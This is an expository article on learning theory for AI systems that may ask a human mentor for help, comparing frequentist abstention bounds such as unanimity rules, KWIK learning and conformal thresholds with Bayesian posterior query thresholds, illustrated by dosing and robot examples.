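# When a learner should ask its mentor: frequentist abstention guarantees and Bayesian posterior thresholds compared

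## What a learner promises when it may ask a mentor

A machine-learning system that makes decisions can be allowed to ask for help. At each step, the system (the learner) either acts on its own or hands the decision to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can choose the action or reveal the right one. Researchers call this a query, though some call it deferring or abstaining. Asking for help suits work in which some errors are permanent, such as surgery or driving. The designer must still decide when the learner should query.

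A learner can use a frequentist or a Bayesian rule to decide when to ask its mentor. A frequentist rule comes with a bound on errors that holds for every possibility in a stated class, or for data sampled in a stated way. A Bayesian rule assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these probabilities as data arrive, and has the learner ask when the updated probabilities make acting too likely to be wrong. The same learner can look safe by one standard and unsafe by the other, even if both calculations are correct.

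### Acting or asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe a simple version of the problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the learner observes an input and either picks an action or queries the mentor, who then shows what they would do with that input. The mentor might be a doctor who oversees AI doctors, or a driver who can take the wheel of a robotic car. The errors that matter most are irreparable. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can make up for some errors that they cannot undo. Below, "irreversible" means irreparable.

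A learner cannot rely on trial and error when errors are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the two actions, and it can try only one. If it has a trusted mentor, it can find out which action the mentor would take before it takes either.

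A more everyday example is Plaut's coffee robot, which was trained on clear worktops and now has a vase in its way. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the data would settle the question for vases, but the same problem would arise with the next unfamiliar object.

Each of those three readings is a hypothesis: a candidate account of the mentor's policy, or of the world, that makes predictions data can test. The learner considers some set of hypotheses, its hypothesis class, and realizability is the assumption that the true account is in that set. A Bayesian learner also gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability before it sees any data, the prior $p(h)$. After data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

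$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(h)\,p(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,p(D \mid h')}$$

Suppose the robot starts with even odds between "the mentor protects ornaments" and "the mentor does not care about them". It then sees the mentor steer carefully round a jug, which had a 90% chance of happening under the first hypothesis and a 30% chance under the second. The posterior probabilities are now 75% for the first and 25% for the second. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study a learner that keeps two such distributions, one over models of the world and one over models of the mentor.

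For now, an error is a step on which the learner acts on its own and acts wrongly. The query rate is the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. Any useful result has to address both, since a learner that always asks makes no errors but leaves every decision to the mentor. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, note the same triviality in prediction, where a procedure that must output a set containing the right answer can output every possible answer.

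Theorists usually require the query rate to fall towards zero as the learner gains experience. For example, a learner that makes 100 queries in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million has cut its query rate from 1% to 0.1%.

### What each promise holds fixed

A claim that a learner's chance of error is at most 5% is incomplete unless it specifies what varies and what is held fixed. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two questions. The first, which can be asked before seeing the data, is how likely the procedure is to lead to the right decision. The second, which makes sense only after seeing the data, is how likely it is that the decision was right given those data. Frequentist methods fit the first question most naturally and Bayesian methods the second, though each can also be used to answer the other.

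Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, draw the line by stating what is random in each case. They do it for intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown quantity, but the distinction carries over to a learner's errors. For a tolerated error level $\delta$, the frequentist promise is

$$\text{for every } h \text{ in the class:}\quad \Pr_{D \sim h}(\text{the learner errs}) \le \delta$$

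and the Bayesian promise is

$$\text{for the } D \text{ actually seen:}\quad \Pr_{h \sim p(h \mid D)}(\text{the learner errs}) \le \delta$$

The upper line holds the truth fixed and averages over the data it might have produced, as if the learner's history were rerun many times in the same world. A coverage guarantee bounds how often a procedure errs over these reruns. A worst-case guarantee is a bound on errors that holds whichever hypothesis in the class is true. A learner can get such bounds by acting only when all surviving hypotheses agree, or by setting its query threshold from past cases.

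The Bayesian approach holds the data fixed and averages over hypotheses. The learner asks its mentor whenever the posterior probability of error exceeds a chosen level, called the credibility threshold.

A coverage guarantee can be true and still be useless in a particular case. Suppose a learner rolls a twenty-sided die, queries its mentor on 1 to 19, and acts blindly on 20. Its chance of error is at most 5% in every possible world, but once the die shows 20, that bound no longer limits its chance of error.

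Less silly versions of this problem arise in statistical practice. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, the particle physicists Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of any single result. Some frequentist constructions return an empty interval for certain data. Anyone who gets one knows it has missed the true value, yet the technique keeps its stated coverage because such failures fall within the permitted error rate. A posterior calculation avoids this problem because it conditions on the observed data, but it has a different one.

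### Ten hypotheses

Suppose a learner has ten hypotheses about its mentor. In the learner's current situation, nine predict that the mentor would choose action A, and the tenth predicts action B. All ten gave the same probability to everything the learner has seen so far, so it cannot use that data to distinguish between them. The learner gets one decision, and its rule is to take A without asking.

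Under any of the first nine hypotheses the rule never errs. Under the tenth it errs every time. Now give the first nine a prior of 11% each and the tenth 1%. Because the data do not discriminate, the posterior equals the prior, and the probability of error is

$$9 \times 0.11 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

The prior-averaged error is 1%. The worst-case error is 100%. Two other rules make useful comparisons:

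| Rule | Prior-averaged error | Worst-case error | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Query with probability 95%, otherwise take A | 0.05% | 5% | 95% |
| Always query | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle row shows how often a learner must query to meet a worst-case bound when the data can't distinguish between the hypotheses. To keep the error at 5% if the tenth hypothesis is true, a learner that otherwise takes A must query at least 95% of the time. Since it can't tell which hypothesis is true, it must query just as often under the other nine, where querying changes nothing. If the same situation were going to recur and the mentor were consistent, one query would be enough for all later occurrences. The problem is therefore limited to situations that may not recur, which are the ones where irreversible errors occur.

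The meaning of the 1% depends on whether the prior describes anything real. If a thousand copies of the learner each face this decision with a different mentor, and about one mentor in a hundred fits the tenth hypothesis, there will be about ten errors. If all thousand have the same mentor, the average is still ten errors, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a thousand. The average may be all that matters when errors can be repaired, but when they are irreversible, the second pattern is much more alarming even though its average is the same.

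The 1% average error also depends on the prior. A colleague who gives the tenth hypothesis a prior probability of 30% gets an average error of 30% from the same rule and data. Snell and Griffiths state that, in general, the largest prior-averaged error over all possible priors equals the largest error at any single truth. Here the worst prior puts all its weight on the tenth hypothesis, which makes the average error 100%. To satisfy every possible prior at once, a Bayesian would therefore have to offer a worst-case guarantee, which is why such a guarantee is both strong and hard to achieve.

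One participant in the online dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* defends the Bayesian approach on the grounds that some worlds are more likely than others beforehand, and one wants to do better in those. This is persuasive if the tenth hypothesis is that the mentor likes broken vases, but much less so if it is that the patient is allergic to the drug and the 1% was somebody's guess.

The example is artificial, but the statistics behind it are real. Heinrich and colleagues prove that Bayesian intervals reach their stated coverage when it is averaged over the possible true values, weighted by the prior. They also warn that in some problems 95% credible intervals (ranges holding 95% of the posterior) can have zero coverage for particular true values, the same failure as with the tenth hypothesis. In the simplest counting problem they treat, however, the Bayesian 90% upper limits cover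 the truth at least 90% of the time at every true rate. Haußmann and colleagues explain that with enough data and a well-specified model, the prior's influence fades and credible and confidence intervals come to coincide. But a learner about to do something irreversible for the first time often lacks that much data.

### What to settle before building a rule

Before choosing between a frequentist guarantee and a Bayesian threshold, a designer has to decide which error to bound, which assumptions to allow, and how many queries the mentor can answer.

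A bound on how often a learner disagrees with its mentor is different from a bound on how often it causes a catastrophe, because a learner may depart from what the mentor would have done without causing harm. Small risks also accumulate over time. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 per step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps unharmed is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore multiplies the per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe and judges the learner on the product. Most learning theory requires only that regret, the learner's shortfall, go to zero when averaged over steps. By that standard, a thousand errors in a million steps is a good result. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero as the time horizon grows, which rules out a learner that keeps causing occasional catastrophes.

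Some assumptions are unavoidable, as Heaven or Hell shows. The Bayesian needs a prior that gives weight to the truth, or to something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate or approximate. Frequentists need no prior, but they make other assumptions. They may assume exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of past and new cases does not depend on their order. They may assume, as Plaut and colleagues do, that an action the mentor endorsed in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their positive results also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class, which is still a realizability assumption.

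A budget for queries has to cover more than the time the mentor spends answering. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person, and penalize separately the interruption, the person's answering time, and each period a task stays unfinished. They show that an agent's own uncertainty is not enough to decide whether it should ask. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, and ranking questions by assessing each agent separately is never optimal. A threshold that suits one learner may therefore be wrong for ten learners who share a mentor.

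None of this determines how many queries are worth making to avoid one error. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues treat queries and errors as two separate objectives because, they argue, it is unclear how to choose a weight for combining them. Keeping them separate seems right when the errors are catastrophes.

### How good the mentor is

Both kinds of promise depend on how good the mentor is. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, regret is the gap between the learner's performance and the mentor's. If the mentor has a 60% chance of getting through the whole period without catastrophe, a learner with a regret of one percentage point has a 59% chance. The theorem still holds, even though the learner has a 41% chance of catastrophe. Realizability does not help, because a hypothesis class can contain the exact policy of a terrible mentor. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that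 high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to drop the application if no such mentor exists.

Their learner could not discover that its mentor was bad, either. It observes the mentor's choices but never the payoffs, so more queries make it a more faithful copy. Cohen and Hutter's Bayesian learner does observe rewards, and they prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and may exceed it. This still guarantees only the mentor's level of performance. They also warn that a supervisor who watches and steps in when needed may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust that person never to wander into one.

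Wang and colleagues assume that the human's answers are correct, which lets them study timing by itself. Evidence from practice suggests that answers get worse as people are asked more questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

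Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for these prompts, and it is easier to approve a proposed action without thinking than to choose one that way. The form of the question also seems to matter, since users of the product reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Still, if even part of that decline carries over to mentors who choose actions, the mentor's quality depends on the query rate, and we can no longer assume that always querying is the safe rule. A learner that asked ten times as often could do more harm and still satisfy every guarantee that compares it with its mentor.

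## Acting only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

A learner can avoid errors altogether by asking whenever two hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out disagree about what to do. This works if the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation and the hypothesis class contains the true account of the mentor. With the ten hypotheses above, the learner would have asked because the tenth disagreed with the others, even though the tenth had a prior of only 1%.

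Under the unanimity rule, a learner acts only when every surviving hypothesis agrees. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) calls this the enumeration algorithm, and most later work on abstention either builds on it or tries to make it more efficient.

### The rule and its proof

The learner does the following:

1. Start with the whole class as the surviving set.
2. When a situation arrives, work out which action each surviving hypothesis predicts.
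3. If they all predict the same action, take it.
4. Otherwise query the mentor, and delete every hypothesis that predicted something other than the mentor's answer.

Suppose a hospital's automated system receives requests for a drug in doses of 1 to 8 units, and gives or withholds each one. Its mentor is a doctor who gives any dose up to some limit and withholds anything larger. The system has eight hypotheses, one for each possible limit from 1 to 8, and the true limit is 6.

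| Dose requested | Limits still possible | What the system does | Doctor's answer | Limits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 8 | Queries | Give | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | Gives the dose | Not asked | 5 to 8 |
| 7 | 5 to 8 | Queries | Withhold | 5 and 6 |
| 8 | 5 and 6 | Withholds the dose | Not asked | 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 5 and 6 | Queries | Give | 6 |

After three queries the system knows the limit and never has to ask again.

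This learner never errs when it acts. The mentor's answers all come from the true hypothesis, so they can never rule it out of the surviving set. The learner acts only when every hypothesis in that set agrees, including the true one, so it does what the mentor would have done.

The bound on queries takes one more step. When the learner queries, at least two survivors disagree, so any answer refutes at least one of them. After $q$ queries at most $|H| - q$ hypotheses are left, where $|H|$ is the size of the class. The true one is always among them, so

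$$1 \le |H| - q, \quad\text{which gives}\quad q \le |H| - 1.$$

The system above could have needed all seven queries this allows. If the true limit is 8 and the requests arrive in the order 2, 3, 4, and so on up to 8, each answer eliminates only one limit. A learner that could choose its own questions would start in the middle and need only three, but this system can't choose the order in which patients arrive.

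The argument uses no prior and no assumption about where the situations come from, so an adversary could choose them. It also holds for any length of time. With 1,000 hypotheses and a million steps, the learner asks on less than 0.1% of steps.

### Knows what it knows

Li and colleagues generalise this into a framework they call KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The learner has to predict some output, which may be a number such as a cost or a probability. The designer fixes an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. An adversary picks the true hypothesis from the class and then picks the inputs one at a time. On each input the learner either predicts or says "I don't know", which here means a query. A KWIK learner has to meet two conditions:

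- With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction in the whole run is within $\epsilon$ of the truth.
- The number of queries never exceeds a bound $B(\epsilon, \delta)$, ideally a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe the class.

One bad prediction makes the whole run a failure. This is much stricter than a bound on the per-step error rate, and it suits irreversible errors better. The unanimity rule meets the definition with $\epsilon = \delta = 0$ and $B = |H| - 1$. The definition does not specify how the learner decides when to ask, so a learner that keeps a posterior could also satisfy it.

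Real mentors are not perfectly consistent, and KWIK allows for noisy answers. Suppose a doctor approves a certain kind of request some fixed share of the time, and the learner has to estimate that share. It can query until the average is reliable, and Li and colleagues show that

$$B(\epsilon,\delta) = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

queries are enough. For an estimate within 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure, that is 185 queries. If the doctor could simply state the share, one would do.

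Noise also means that a single answer can no longer refute a hypothesis, so Li and colleagues have the learner compare the hypotheses' accumulated errors. Take two hypotheses about the chance that the doctor approves. When their predictions are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the learner uses the average. When they are further apart, it queries, records the answer as 1 or 0, and adds to each hypothesis's total the squared difference between its prediction and the answer. After $n$ such queries, the learner drops the hypothesis with the higher total, and the chance that this is the accurate one is at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/8}$. At the same accuracy and failure probability, their bound is 3,276 queries to choose between two hypotheses that one noise-free answer would have separated. That is the worst case, where the predictions differ by barely more than $\epsilon$. If one hypothesis predicts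 approval 10% of the time and the other 90%, the same inequality gives only 52 queries.

None of this helps with a mentor who is wrong in the same way every time.

### What certainty costs

Suppose the mentor treats every input alike except one, and the learner doesn't know which one. If an input is a string of $n$ bits, there are $2^n$ hypotheses, one for each possible exception. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use this class to show how badly the unanimity rule can do. Whenever a new input arrives, it is the exception under one surviving hypothesis, so the learner has to ask. An ordinary answer rules out only that hypothesis, so with 20 bits the learner may need 1,048,575 queries.

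A learner that never asks and always assumes the ordinary answer makes only one error, because after seeing that error it knows the exception.

Learning theorists call this second count a mistake bound. It is the most errors a learner can make if it must always act and sees the right answer afterwards. A KWIK learner that guesses instead of asking makes at most as many errors as it would have made queries, so a class's mistake bound is never larger than its KWIK bound, and it can be exponentially smaller. For any finite class, a learner that follows the majority of surviving hypotheses makes at most $\log_2 |H|$ errors, because each error eliminates at least half of them. Li and colleagues give the example of conjunctions, which are rules of the form "act only if all of these conditions hold". With $n$ possible conditions, a learner that is allowed to err can learn the rule with at most $n+1$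 errors, but one that must never err can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ queries.

The unanimity rule's million queries serve a purpose, because the learner doesn't know which input is the exception. The guesser errs only once, but on the one input that the mentor would have treated differently. If that input is the patient with the allergy, this is the error the designer wanted to prevent. A malign hypothesis can force the same number of queries by agreeing with the truth everywhere except on one input.

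The size of the class is often a poor guide to the number of queries. Li and colleagues describe an agent learning the costs of travelling along different roads. Each road has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so there are infinitely many hypotheses. The agent has seen that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. It can be certain that [0, 1, 1] costs 2, since every set of weights that fits both observations gives $3 - 1 = 2$. It can't yet determine the cost of [0, 0, 1]. With $d$ weights, an agent that reasons like this makes at most $d$ queries. If the observed costs are noisy, the known bound grows to roughly $d^3/\epsilon^4$.

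Li and colleagues left open whether some "dimension" of a class could be used to derive KWIK bounds. Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025) answered this exactly, in *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, for a learner that acts in a changing environment and may ask an expert for the best action. They require every action taken without a query to be optimal, and prove that the smallest achievable number of queries is the eluder dimension of the policy class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) informally describes the eluder dimension as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points one must observe before the value at any other point is known. For policies, it is the length of the longest list of situations in which, at each situation, some policy in the class differs from the true policy after matching it on everything earlier in the list.

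The length of the longest such list is also the most queries the unanimity rule can make. Each time the learner queries, some surviving hypothesis disagrees with the true policy after matching it on every previous query, so the queried situations form a list of this kind. The maximum is seven queries for the eight dose limits and 1,048,575 for the 20-bit exception. Hanneke and colleagues also handle experts who give noisy answers, using a nearly minimal number of queries.

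### Allowing a fixed number of errors

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many fewer queries a learner could make if it were allowed a few errors. In their method for one error, with 1,000 hypotheses, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses in the minority. If there are fewer than $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, it acts with the majority, and otherwise it queries.

Before the first error, every query removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there are at most 31 queries. If the learner acts and is wrong, only the minority of at most 31 hypotheses survives, and the unanimity rule then takes at most 30 more queries. The total is about 60, instead of 999 with the unanimity rule alone. In general, a learner allowed $k$ errors needs at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ queries.

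They point out that this is the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time, as in the worst sequence of doses above. With two eggs, you can skip floors, because you still have one left if the first breaks. In a building of 100 storeys, that reduces the worst case from 100 drops to 14.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) worked out the best possible trade-off between errors and queries for every hypothesis class in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. They treat learning as a game in which an adversary picks inputs and answers, and the learner has a budget of $k$ errors. The extended Littlestone dimension is the largest number of steps on which the adversary can force either an error or a query. When the surviving hypotheses disagree, their learner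 works out how many such steps the adversary could still force after each of the two actions and after a query, then chooses the option with the smallest worst case. No deterministic learner can guarantee a lower total of errors and queries.

For a finite class, they prove that the total is at most the largest $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i} \le |H|.$$

Thresholds such as the dose limits reach this bound exactly, so they are as hard as any class of their size. With 1,000 hypotheses, the two results give:

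| Errors allowed | Queries at most (Sayedi and colleagues) | Errors plus queries at most (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 |

The zero-error row corresponds to the unanimity rule. Almost all of the saving comes from allowing the first error, which may be too dangerous when a single error can kill someone.

The relaxed rule is also close to a Bayesian one. If all hypotheses start with equal prior probability and the answers are noise-free, the survivors have equal posterior probability. The share of survivors in the minority is then the posterior probability that the majority is wrong, so acting when the minority is small enough means using a credibility threshold. Here, though, the threshold comes from a worst-case budget and changes as the set of surviving hypotheses shrinks.

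For some hypothesis classes, the trade-off between errors and queries is abrupt. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a mentor that gives the same answer on all but at most $l$ of infinitely many inputs. A learner allowed $l$ errors needs no queries, but one allowed only $l-1$ may need an unlimited number.

In other cases it matters which errors the learner makes. Sayedi and colleagues study a mentor who intervenes whenever a relevant alarm is on, and a learner that has to find out which of $n$ alarms are relevant. The learner intervenes if an alarm it knows to be relevant is on, and doesn't if the only alarms on are ones it knows to be irrelevant. Otherwise, if exactly one undecided alarm is on, it asks, which settles that alarm. If two or more are on, it intervenes, and if this was wrong it learns that all of them are irrelevant. Each error settles at least two alarms, so a learner that makes $M$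 errors makes at most $n - 2M$ queries, and $M$ is never more than $n/2$. With 20 alarms and four errors, that is at most 12 queries. All of these errors are unnecessary interventions, so if intervening is the safe thing to do, the trade-off seems much better than the error count suggests.

Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that the relaxed rule needs the right answer after every step, including those on which the learner acted. The strict rule doesn't, because its unqueried actions are always right. If the mentor speaks only when asked, a learner that wrongly assumes the ordinary answer may never find out, and could repeat the error indefinitely.

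### Learning from a batch of examples

The unanimity rule also works for a learner that gets all its examples at once and then has to act or abstain without further help. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a classifier of this kind. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the training examples, predicts where they all agree, and rejects all other inputs. If the true hypothesis is in the class and the labels are noise-free, the classifier never errs when it predicts, even after a finite sample, but this guarantee does not determine how often it predicts.

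When the hypotheses are thresholds, the learner rarely abstains once it has seen enough examples. Suppose the dose can be any real number and the learner has seen $m$ requests with the doctor's answers. The surviving hypotheses disagree only about doses between the largest one the doctor gave and the smallest one the doctor withheld. A new request in that gap must be either the largest that the doctor would give or the smallest that the doctor would withhold among all $m+1$ requests. If the requests are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most $2/(m+1)$, so after 99 examples the learner abstains on at most 2% of new requests on average.

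The doses need to be random, because an adversary who chose them could keep the same learner asking forever by always picking one inside the gap.

More examples don't always reduce abstention. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, each hypothesis divides the plane with a straight line, and the mentor treats every point on the circle alike. For any point the learner hasn't seen, some line separates it from all the training examples. A surviving hypothesis therefore treats that point differently, so the learner abstains on every new input, however many examples it has. But if the mentor's line cuts the circle into two sizeable arcs, then once the learner has examples from both, the surviving hypotheses disagree only near the two places where the answer changes. The abstention rate stays high when the class allows an exception at any input and the data don't rule those exceptions out.

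*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) later connected this to active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request and tries to request few. It shows that a class with a rapidly falling abstention rate can also be learned from few requested labels. Linear classifiers have this property when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

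### Random inputs mixed with hostile ones

A deployed learner may face mostly ordinary inputs and some chosen by an adversary. Two papers from 2026 study such a stream. The ordinary inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the adversary can insert as many others as it likes, but every input is labeled correctly. Errors on any input count against the learner, while abstentions count only on ordinary inputs, and the learner never finds out which those were.

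The difficulty of a class in this setting depends on its VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible combination. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold permits a larger dose while ruling out a smaller one.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, replace the count of surviving hypotheses with a measure of how much the survivors can still disagree about ordinary inputs. The learner computes what this measure would be after each possible answer. If it would stay large either way, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that leaves more disagreement, so that an error at least removes a lot of it. The measure starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$, where $\beta$ is a setting the designer chooses, and never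 falls below 1. Each error cuts it by at least a quarter, so the number of errors is at most

$$\frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}.$$

The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most $2T/\beta$ over $T$ steps. For thresholds over a million steps, setting $\beta = T$ gives at most 48 errors and at most two expected abstentions on those inputs.

That result requires the learner to know the distribution of ordinary inputs. Without this knowledge, the bounds on errors and abstentions are far higher. In February, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that every class of finite VC dimension can still be learned, with errors and abstentions each growing roughly as $T^{3/4}$. By November, Blanchard and colleagues had reduced this to $\sqrt{dT}$, against an adversary who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Over a million steps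 with $d = 1$, and ignoring constants, this lowers each from about 32,000 to 1,000. More generally, the learner can trade $T^{\alpha}$ errors for $dT^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better for all classes.

Yu and Blanchard prove that, for some class of VC dimension 1, any learner can be forced either to make at least 1/32 of an error in expectation or to abstain on ordinary inputs in at least half of all steps. A designer who wants to keep the expected number of errors over the learner's whole life below 0.03 therefore can't also promise that queries will become rare. This result counts only abstentions on ordinary inputs. The model doesn't penalize abstaining on inserted inputs, but those abstentions also take up the mentor's time.

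The known guarantees against an adversary who adapts to the learner cover fewer classes and can be very loose. For linear classifiers with $p$ features, the abstention bound contains the factor $p^5 \log^5 T$. With ten features and a million steps, this factor alone is about 50 billion, so the bound is of no practical use at that scale.

These papers also assume that the learner sees the right answer after it acts. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies the feedback a mentor actually gives, where the learner sees the answer only if it abstains. The learner abstains with probability $p$ and otherwise takes an action that some surviving hypothesis recommends. If $p$ is 1%, a bad hypothesis makes about a hundred errors on average before a random query rules it out. A larger $p$ rules it out sooner but requires more queries. Gangrade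 and colleagues show that a learner allowed $T^{\mu}$ errors needs about $T^{1-\mu}$ more abstentions than the hypothesis that makes no errors and abstains least, and that no method has a better dependence on $T$.

### How failure shows

A learner that follows the unanimity rule may never stop asking its mentor for help. This failure is easy to see, and it means the hypothesis class is too rich for the inputs the learner meets. If the class is finite, the learner still makes at most $|H|-1$ queries, but a mentor who answers 100 a day would need almost 29 years to answer the 1,048,575 queries that the 20-bit exception can require.

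The surviving set may also become empty. If the mentor's answers are noise-free, this proves that the true hypothesis was never in the class, and Li and colleagues use it as a test for that. In practice, the mentor may instead have contradicted themselves. In either case the guarantee no longer holds, and the learner should hand over every decision until somebody finds the cause.

Neither symptom has to appear. Suppose the doctor with the limit of 6 makes one slip and approves a dose of 7. This deletes the true hypothesis and leaves only limits 7 and 8. If the system later asks about 8 and the doctor says to withhold it, the system settles on 7. It will then give 7 units to every patient who needs them, although the doctor would have withheld that dose, and it will never ask again. The system also gives a wrong dose without asking if the doctor withholds 3 units from patients on blood thinners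 and no hypothesis mentions blood thinners, because all the surviving hypotheses agree on giving the dose.

Random queries like those of Gangrade and colleagues would expose both problems, provided the learner makes them even when all surviving hypotheses agree. The doctor's first refusal of one of these doses would refute every remaining hypothesis and leave the set empty. At a query rate of 1%, this would take about a hundred patients on average.

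## Setting the query threshold from calibration data

The unanimity rule assumes realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the truth. Nobody can write down such a class for a robot that plans with a large language model, but the designer may have a few hundred past cases with the mentor's answers. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, uses those cases to set a query threshold. It assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable instead of assuming realizability, and it limits how often the learner errs instead of ruling errors out.

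### From scores to a query rule

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the data that trained the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe for it. Adapted to a learner with a mentor and a tolerated error rate $e$, it goes as follows:

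1. Choose a score that is high when an action seems wrong for a situation. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for that action.
2. In each of $n$ calibration cases, compute the score of the action the mentor chose.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-e) \rceil$.
4. In a new situation, keep every action whose score is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one remains, take it. Otherwise query.

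With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. Suppose a hospital's system chooses between a full dose, a half dose and no dose, and the 90th smallest score is 0.6. An action then passes if the model gives it a probability of at least 40%.

| Probability of full, half and no dose | Actions that pass | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 10%, 5% | Full | Gives the full dose |
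| 50%, 45%, 5% | Full and half | Queries |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | None | Queries |

The proof is a matter of counting. Add the new case to the 99 old ones, and score it by the action the mentor would choose if asked. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The mentor's action passes exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, so it passes with a probability of 90%. In general,

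$$\Pr(\text{the mentor's action passes}) \ge \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-e) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-e.$$

The learner acts wrongly only when the mentor's action does not pass, so its chance of error is at most $e$. Ties can only raise the coverage, which is the chance that the mentor's action passes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, without ties, coverage exceeds $1-e$ by at most $1/(n+1)$.

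The argument doesn't assume that the model is good. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, though the resulting sets would be useless. A learner with a bad model has to query its mentor more often.

The 10% is a share of all cases, including those the learner hands to the mentor. If the learner queries on 80% of cases and errs on another 10%, it is wrong half the times it acts, and the guarantee still holds. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore targets the chance of being right given that the model answers. A bound on errors over all cases is more useful to a hospital counting harmed patients, but a nurse deciding whether to double-check a dose needs to know how often the learner is wrong when it acts.

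A weak model has to ask often, whatever the method. Suppose a model would be wrong on 20% of cases if it never asked, and the designer wants at most 5% of the actions it takes without asking to be wrong. Even if it queried only on cases it would have got wrong, it would need to query on 15.8% of all cases. More generally, when the model's error rate $\mu$ is above the target $e$, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution must abstain on at least $(\mu-e)/(1-e)$ of inputs. Kotte proved this bound, which appears in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026).

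### What rare catastrophes demand

When there are too few calibration cases, $k$ is larger than $n$ and there is no $k$-th smallest score. The convention is to make the threshold infinite, so that every action passes and the learner always queries. A usable threshold requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{e} - 1.$$

Nine calibration cases are enough for an error rate of 10%, but 0.1% takes 999 and one in a million takes 999,999. A learner may need a rate that low. If it will make 10,000 irreversible decisions and should have at most a 1% chance of getting any wrong, the simplest way to guarantee this is to limit the chance of error on each decision to one in a million, since the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances.

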